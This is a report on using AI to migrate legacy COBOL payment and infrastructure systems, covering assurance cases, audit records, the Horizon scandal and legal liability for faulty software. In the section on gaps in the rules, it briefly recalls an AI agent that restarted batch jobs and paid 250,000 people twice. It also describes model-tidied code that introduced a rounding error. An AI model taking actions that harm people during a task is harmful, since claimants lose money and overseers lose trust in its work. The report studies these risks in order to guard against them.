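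A reviewer's prediction also shows the agency whether she knows the rule. If she can't say what the program should pay, her approval means only that the output looked reasonable to her. The agency then needs to find another reviewer or compare the output with the old program's.

Rehearsals of manual operation should include faults that the trainer knows about but the operators don't, as Bainbridge suggested for simulators. They should also cover calling for help as well as making the repair. The agency could require operators to call an expert after 15 minutes without a diagnosis and the supplier after 30, then measure whether they do. The colonoscopy study makes it plausible that skills fade within months, but it didn't test whether rehearsals prevent this, and Bainbridge's remedies were only proposals.

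The agency also has to keep its two experts employed until the deadline for going back to the old system has passed. Retention pay that halved each expert's yearly risk of leaving from 20% to 10% would raise the chance that both are still there after three years from 26% to 53%. That would still leave a 47% chance of losing at least one, so the agency would also need to train successors. Anderson, in the Texas McCombs article, recommends making formal mentoring part of senior programmers' performance goals.

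The experts shouldn't spend all that time approving AI output. When the CAA's panel asked about having specialists on site at all hours, NATS estimated that it would need 102 more engineering staff and warned that the additional staff might struggle to keep their expertise, because its existing specialists gained theirs by working on projects. The benefits experts could write some of the replacement themselves and let trainees make small changes to the COBOL under supervision. The evidence for this arrangement is limited to Anderson's interviews and one operator's experience, and no trial has compared it with others.

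### Whether AI explanations can rebuild lost expertise

An agency whose experts have already left can't follow much of this advice. It could argue that AI makes losing them less serious, because a new programmer can question a model about any paragraph of COBOL until the answer makes sense, whereas the operators Bainbridge wrote about couldn't ask a control system why it had opened a valve.

Some experiments support this. InfoQ reports that in Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person trial in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. In both trials, participants chose how to use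 the AI, so better learners may have been more likely to ask questions. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports one trial in which a group taught with ChatGPT did better on an unaided practical assessment.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate results but worsened their later results without it. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. An agency could therefore tell trainees to ask the AI for explanations and to attempt each problem themselves before seeing an answer.

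The people running these trials knew the right answers and could mark a test. The benefits system is harder to oversee because the model might explain the widows' exception fluently but wrongly, with nobody left who knows enough to object. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. It also cites work in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well when they had learned very little, so a trainee's confidence is poor evidence of expertise.

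The agency could test the claim before its experts leave. It would randomly split 20 programmers who are new to the system into two groups. Both groups would study the code and documents for three months, but only one would also get AI explanations. Then, without AI, everyone would predict the payments on 100 unfamiliar claims (including rare ones), diagnose ten faults in a copy of the system, and say where in the code a change in the law belongs. The two experts would take the same test. The agency would check the predicted payments against the old program's output and the diagnoses against logs.

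If the AI-taught group did clearly better than the other group and came close to the experts, the explanations would have rebuilt much of the lost expertise. Repeating the test six months later would show whether that expertise lasted. With ten people in each group, the test could detect only a large difference.

Someone might object that testing the trainees without AI is unfair because they will always have it at work. The agency could repeat the test with AI available and include some wrong explanations. If the trainees rejected those and still matched the experts, they could probably supervise the system while the model was running. Their scores without AI would show how they might cope when the model was down.

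## Making the safety argument and answering for failure

Suppose the benefits agency has finished with the heating supplement and now wants to move its main payment run, which pays 500,000 people a night, from COBOL to Java. Someone has to sign off on the move, but the evidence is spread across test reports, rule descriptions, mismatch logs and two experts' memories, and the head of the agency cannot review it all. An assurance case brings this evidence together in a structured, written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

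### How an assurance case works

An assurance case starts with a testable **claim**, such as "the new system pays the same amounts as the COBOL system", which staff can check every night. "The new payment system is safe" is too vague to test. The **context** states what the claim covers, such as the program version, the machines and the benefit rules in force. The **argument** explains why the **evidence** supports the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones. Engineers also record **doubts**, which specialists call defeaters. These are reasons why the claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate.

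Teams can easily collect evidence and neglect to argue how it supports their safety claims. For example, a clean parallel run in March does not support a claim about April's rate update, no matter how many payments matched.

A system's long service can also lead people to assume it is safe before they have shown that it is. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the contractor preparing the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The agency could make the same mistake with COBOL code that has issued payments since the 1980s. It should therefore ask someone outside the project to try to refute the safety case before anyone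 signs it.

### A short case for the payment run

The agency's main claim could be that, in the year after cutover, no more than 120 of the 120 million payments sent to the bank will differ from the COBOL amount without an approved reason. The claim would apply to the current set of benefits, one annual rate change, and a named version of the Java program, with the COBOL program still running every night for comparison. It would not cover whether the COBOL amounts are what the law requires.

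| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response to the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team knows everything the run reads and writes | Parser's list, file transfer logs, a year of recordings | Some jobs run less than once a year | Look in the scheduler for jobs that never ran that year |
| The Java calculates the same payments | Replay of a year's claims, rate-change rehearsals, a month's parallel run | The tests may miss rounding faults | Plant rounding defects and add tests until they catch them |
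| Code with no known purpose cannot cause an unnoticed wrong payment | Fixed-rule translation, and an alarm whenever such code runs | The code may alter a file that affects later payments | Compare the files as well as the payments |
| Staff can stop a wrong payment before the bank receives it | Nightly comparison, timed rehearsals of paying the COBOL amounts | Both versions may receive the same faulty data | Check the payment file against a separate list of claimants due |

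Suppose the head of the agency is 95% confident in each of these four claims. If the main claim needed all four to be true, her 5% doubts could add up to 20%, which would leave her only 80% confident in it. But the fourth claim partly backs up the second, because the nightly comparison can catch a calculation error that the tests missed. Whoever writes the argument should therefore state which claims must all be true and which ones protect against the failure of another.

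In the third row, the agency must admit "we do not know what this code is for". Suppose the parser lists 1,200 paragraphs in the payment run. The experts can explain 1,186 of them, and the other 14 never ran during the year of recordings. The case should name those 14 paragraphs and treat them as a doubt about the main claim. They should not go in an appendix of known limitations, which the person signing may never read. Listing them in the context as "unused code" would be worse, because it would turn a doubt into an assumption.

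The agency can compensate for this ignorance without removing it. Engineers can translate the 14 COBOL paragraphs into Java by fixed rules and forbid models from tidying the code later. The Java program can alert staff when one of these paragraphs runs, so that they hold the claim and pay the amount the COBOL program calculates. A solver may also find an input that reaches one of the paragraphs, and running the old program on that input would show what the paragraph does. A language model's explanation of a paragraph's purpose cannot replace these measures unless somebody can check it against a document or a person's memory.

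Most of these measures depend on the COBOL still running, so the safety case expires when the agency wants to turn the COBOL off. If some COBOL paragraphs are still unexplained then, the agency can send the rare claims that reach them to a clerk, or it could accept the risk openly and name the official who accepted it. A new model, a change in benefit law or an expert's resignation should also reopen the case.

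### How responsibility scatters

Suppose the Java version omits the widows' exception, and a dozen widows a year lose money. All five parties involved may have truthful defenses, and none of those defenses would repay the widows. The agency operates the system, but it relied on an integrator, the company it hired to do the rewrite. The integrator built exactly what the agency's approved specification described. The model supplier told customers in its terms to check the output. The company that originally wrote the COBOL never promised that anyone could translate it, and may no longer exist. The official who approved the cutover had a report showing that every test had passed.

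Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that software contracts commonly exclude any guarantee of error-free operation. Confirmations passed along a chain of suppliers also provide little assurance, and a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer after he relied on them.

Claimants deal only with the agency, so it should correct their payments first and then recover the cost from its suppliers. Before work starts, the contracts need to specify who must hand over records, who investigates and who pays for a correction. The agency should put one person's name beside each row of the assurance case. The official who signs cannot know every line of code, but can be held responsible for asking who tested the rate change and what happens to the 14 paragraphs. Holding the official responsible is fair only if they had enough time and the authority to refuse.

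### Records that let someone trace an error

In an earlier example, a claimant was owed three days of a $100 weekly benefit. The COBOL paid $42.84, but Java code that a model had tidied paid $42.85. An investigator needs to be able to trace the $42.85 payment back to its cause.

The payment record should identify the inputs and the exact version of the program. The agency can then use its version control system, which stores every change to the code, to find the change that introduced the faulty line. For that change, the agency needs the model's exact version and settings, the full prompt, and any definitions or other code that the model received. A link from each Java line to its COBOL source would show that the original truncated twice and the new line only once. The approval record should show who approved the change, which version they saw and what they checked. The test results, with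 their inputs, would show that nobody had tested a claim for part of a week.

The investigator can also use the same records to find other programs that may have the same fault. If the records show that this model and prompt tidied 140 of the agency's 2,000 programs, the investigator can start with those 140. Without the records, the investigator would have to suspect all 2,000.

The agency has to keep the output as well as the prompt, because a model may produce different output from the same prompt the next day, and its supplier may withdraw that version. The agency should store all these records where neither the agent nor the project team can alter them, and keep them for as long as a claimant can appeal or sue. Some prompts will contain claimants' details, so it should also limit access.

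### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Horizon was an accounting system, with no AI, that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 in branches run by subpostmasters, most of them self-employed. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often treated the shortfall as theft.

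Software faults could create such a shortfall when no money was missing. In one case, someone pressed a key repeatedly while the screen was frozen, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 cash transfer four times. Its total for the transfer was then £32,000, so it reported £24,000 missing.

Between 1999 and 2015, more than 700 branch managers were convicted of crimes and around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Some went to prison, and others used their savings to cover the supposed losses. Lee Castleton, who challenged the Post Office in a civil case, went bankrupt. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that the High Court concluded in December 2019 that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls. In 2024, Parliament passed a law to quash the remaining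 convictions.

Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* cites evidence to the public inquiry that the Post Office knew of bugs a subpostmaster could not have noticed, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025, concentrating on the harm to people and on compensation. He found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that the system's data were always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

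Williams had not published his final report when the police gave their latest update. The police were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. They had earlier expected to have case files ready for prosecutors in late 2027 or early 2028, at least eight years after the High Court's conclusion.

An institution can make serious mistakes if it trusts an individual record because its software is nearly always right. Suppose the benefits system makes 10 million payments a month and wrongly records an overpayment once in every 100,000, while 50 claimants a month commit a fraud that leaves the same record. The system then produces 100 false records a month, so 100 of the 150 people under suspicion are innocent, even though the software is right 99.999% of the time. Its overall reliability is weak evidence for any one accusation because the agency has selected the cases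 where something looks wrong. Investigators need separate evidence, such as a bank statement or a letter the claimant sent.

Responsibility for Horizon was scattered too. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.7 billion in compensation from public funds, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Fujitsu had paid subpostmasters nothing directly and was still discussing its contribution with the government, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. The solicitors' regulator has referred the Post Office's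 former general counsel to a disciplinary tribunal, but only for allegedly failing to cooperate fully with the inquiry. The board advising on compensation is concerned about whether legal regulators have enough power to investigate the lawyers involved, according to *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026).

Time makes such errors harder to prove. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had no information on Capture when he first raised complaints about it. Campaigners had to reconstruct how it worked. The government has since agreed to compensate Capture's users, and in October 2026 it announced an independent investigation into pre-Horizon software. Horizon itself is now an old system that is difficult to leave. The Post Office still uses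 versions of it and has extended Fujitsu's contract to the end of March 2027.

### The legal presumption that computers work

In English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party using a computer-produced document as evidence to show that the computer had operated properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal, and in 2000 a common law presumption replaced the section. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes the presumption from the Commission's report. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, courts presume that computers and other "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time".

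According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the party relying on it must then prove that it was. Showing this is difficult. The subpostmasters could point to a shortfall, but Fujitsu and the Post Office had the error records. The Post Office had also argued for the change in the law, according to Solicitors Journal.

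The presumption's contribution to the scandal is less certain. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. According to DIGIT, the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. Both points have force, but a presumption can affect a trial without anyone mentioning it, because the prosecution never has to prepare a witness who can be asked about known bugs.

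Restoring section 69 might not achieve much by itself. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from 1993, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. A witness could have said the same of Horizon just as sincerely. A duty to disclose known errors, changes and test results would give defendants more evidence for challenging a system's reliability.

Reform has been slow and narrow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025, proposing that reform cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. In March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed abolishing the presumption. Under their amendment, described in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a court could admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it or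 could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated that the government would use the rules of criminal procedure instead.

The main objection to abolition is that almost every criminal case now includes some computer evidence, so proving each system reliable could delay thousands of trials. Lord Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India all have stricter requirements and their courts still function. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Baroness Kidron used the same fact to argue for abolition, asking how something so pervasive could remain above the law. The withdrawn amendment partly met the objection by requiring proof only when there was a reasonable challenge.

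In May 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved limited amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. Its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records concern about "potentially severe consequences" if every case required proof that a computer worked. The committee signed amended rules six weeks later, but its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) does not mention computer evidence. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force in late 2026, and rules of this kind would not abolish it anyway. The peers' question about civil courts, where organisations pursue debts, is still open.

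The benefits agency should apply this lesson before any trial. A claimant accused of keeping an overpayment cannot inspect the Java or COBOL code, so the agency should give her the calculation, the known faults and any alarms or unexplained mismatches that affected her claim, whether or not the law requires it.

### Current legal duties

No single law covers the use of AI on old critical systems. The main rules apply to different organisations and different kinds of harm, and several depend on whether the finished system contains AI.

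| Rule | What it covers | Date | An AI-written payment program with no AI inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Listed uses of AI, including some in infrastructure and public benefits | 2 December 2027 for those uses | Not covered |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Technology risk at banks, insurers and other financial firms | Since 17 January 2025 | Covered at a bank, not at a benefits agency |
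| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury and some property or data damage from defective products, including software | Products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 | Potentially covered, but not for a wrong payment alone |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies' high-impact AI | Issued April 2025, minimum practices due within a year | Probably not covered |
| UK senior managers regime | Named managers at financial firms | Banks since 2016, most other firms by 2019 | Covered at a bank, not at a benefits agency |

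The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Suppliers of high-risk AI must manage its risks, document it, log its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use it must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to supervise it. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

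The water company's pump-scheduling AI is harder to classify. The Act's definition of a safety component includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe a model that might overflow a tank. But the introduction to the Act says that safety components of infrastructure protect it and are not necessary for it to function, and gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. A model that runs the pumps day to day doesn't fit that description well. The company would need legal advice even if its float switch made an overflow very unlikely.

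The **Digital Operational Resilience Act** fits the subject better, although little of it is about AI. It requires most financial firms to assess the risks of their legacy systems at least once a year, and before and after connecting new technology to them. Firms must record, test, approve and verify changes to their systems. The board is ultimately responsible for technology risk, and the firm keeps its legal duties when it hires a supplier. These requirements apply whether a person, a rule-based translator or a language model wrote the changed program.

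**Memorandum M-25-21**, from the White House budget office, classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Without a waiver, an agency must stop using AI that doesn't meet these requirements. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a private power company using the same model has no duties under it.

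British financial regulators can hold a senior manager personally responsible if the firm breaks the rules in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A bank's head of technology therefore has a strong reason to ask how a supplier tested AI-written code. This regime doesn't cover the head of a benefits agency, who answers to ministers, auditors and courts. The industrial safety standards and the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology cover engineering practice, though the guidance is voluntary.

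### What the rules miss

The clearest gap is software that AI has written but that contains no AI. The AI Act applies to systems that infer from the data they receive how to produce an output. A Java program that multiplies a payment by 0.0125 doesn't infer anything, even if a language model wrote every line. The Act sets separate duties for the coding model, but they don't require anyone to compare the Java with the COBOL. The high-risk duties could apply to a model that decides one claimant's eligibility, but might not cover a program in which a model has rewritten the rules for everyone.

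An agent that restarts batch jobs may also fall outside the Act's high-risk list, because it doesn't assess anyone's eligibility and a benefits payment run isn't among the listed kinds of infrastructure. Yet the agent in the earlier example paid 250,000 people twice. AI-written documentation is even less likely to be covered, although a false description can lead a programmer to remove a payment years later.

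The Product Liability Directive closes part of the gap because it treats software as a product, whoever or whatever wrote it. If pump software written by AI floods a house, the owner could claim from the software's manufacturer without proving carelessness, even if the software itself contains no AI. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a widow who lost part of her benefit would have to claim under another law. It also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes.

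A regulator could avoid much of this by basing duties on the change being made instead of the technology used. Any organisation that replaced a critical payment program would have to show how it compared the two versions, what it didn't understand and how it could return to the old one. The Digital Operational Resilience Act already imposes some of these duties in finance. Such a rule would make small changes more expensive, so it would need a threshold based on how many people an error could harm.

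### Whether strict liability would help

Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm but not that anyone was careless. Supporters argue that this suits poorly understood software because a claimant can't discover which of several organisations made a mistake, and a court can't easily decide how much testing would have been reasonable. They also argue that making one organisation pay, whoever made the mistake, gives it a reason to test wherever testing costs less than the harm it prevents. That organisation can then use its contracts to recover part of the cost from the supplier responsible for the defect.

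Opponents worry that organisations will leave old systems unchanged, and the new directive gives some grounds for this worry. Product liability normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, so the maker of a controller from 1988 no longer faces such claims. But a company that substantially modifies the controller and puts it back into service can count as its manufacturer, which starts a new ten-year period. The company's lawyers might reasonably advise against modifying it.

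Suppose an old payment system causes $20 million of harm a year, and a replacement would cause $5 million and save $3 million in running costs. If the operator has to pay only for harm from new software, keeping the old system costs it nothing extra, while replacing it costs a net $2 million a year. The operator therefore keeps the old system, and the public suffers $15 million more harm every year than it would with the replacement. If the operator has to pay for harm from either system, keeping the old one costs $20 million a year and replacing it still costs $2 million, so the operator replaces it.

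In this example, operators keep the old system because the rules treat it more leniently than a new one. Strict rules that applied equally to both would not have this effect, so lawmakers could reduce the problem by making operators of critical systems liable for harm from either. The numbers are invented, though, and real harm from old software is often hard to see. An agency may never count the people its COBOL software has underpaid for 30 years, while journalists would report errors in a new system. Insurers might also refuse to cover software that nobody understands, and AI suppliers might forbid the use of their models on critical systems.

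Liability works less well on public bodies, because taxpayers ultimately pay. It can also encourage concealment. The Post Office fought for years to avoid admitting that Horizon was faulty, and an operator that must pay for every error has a similar motive. Strict liability therefore needs strong disclosure rules. Under the new directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A subpostmaster with a similar right could have asked for Fujitsu's records of known errors, and a refusal would have counted against the Post Office.
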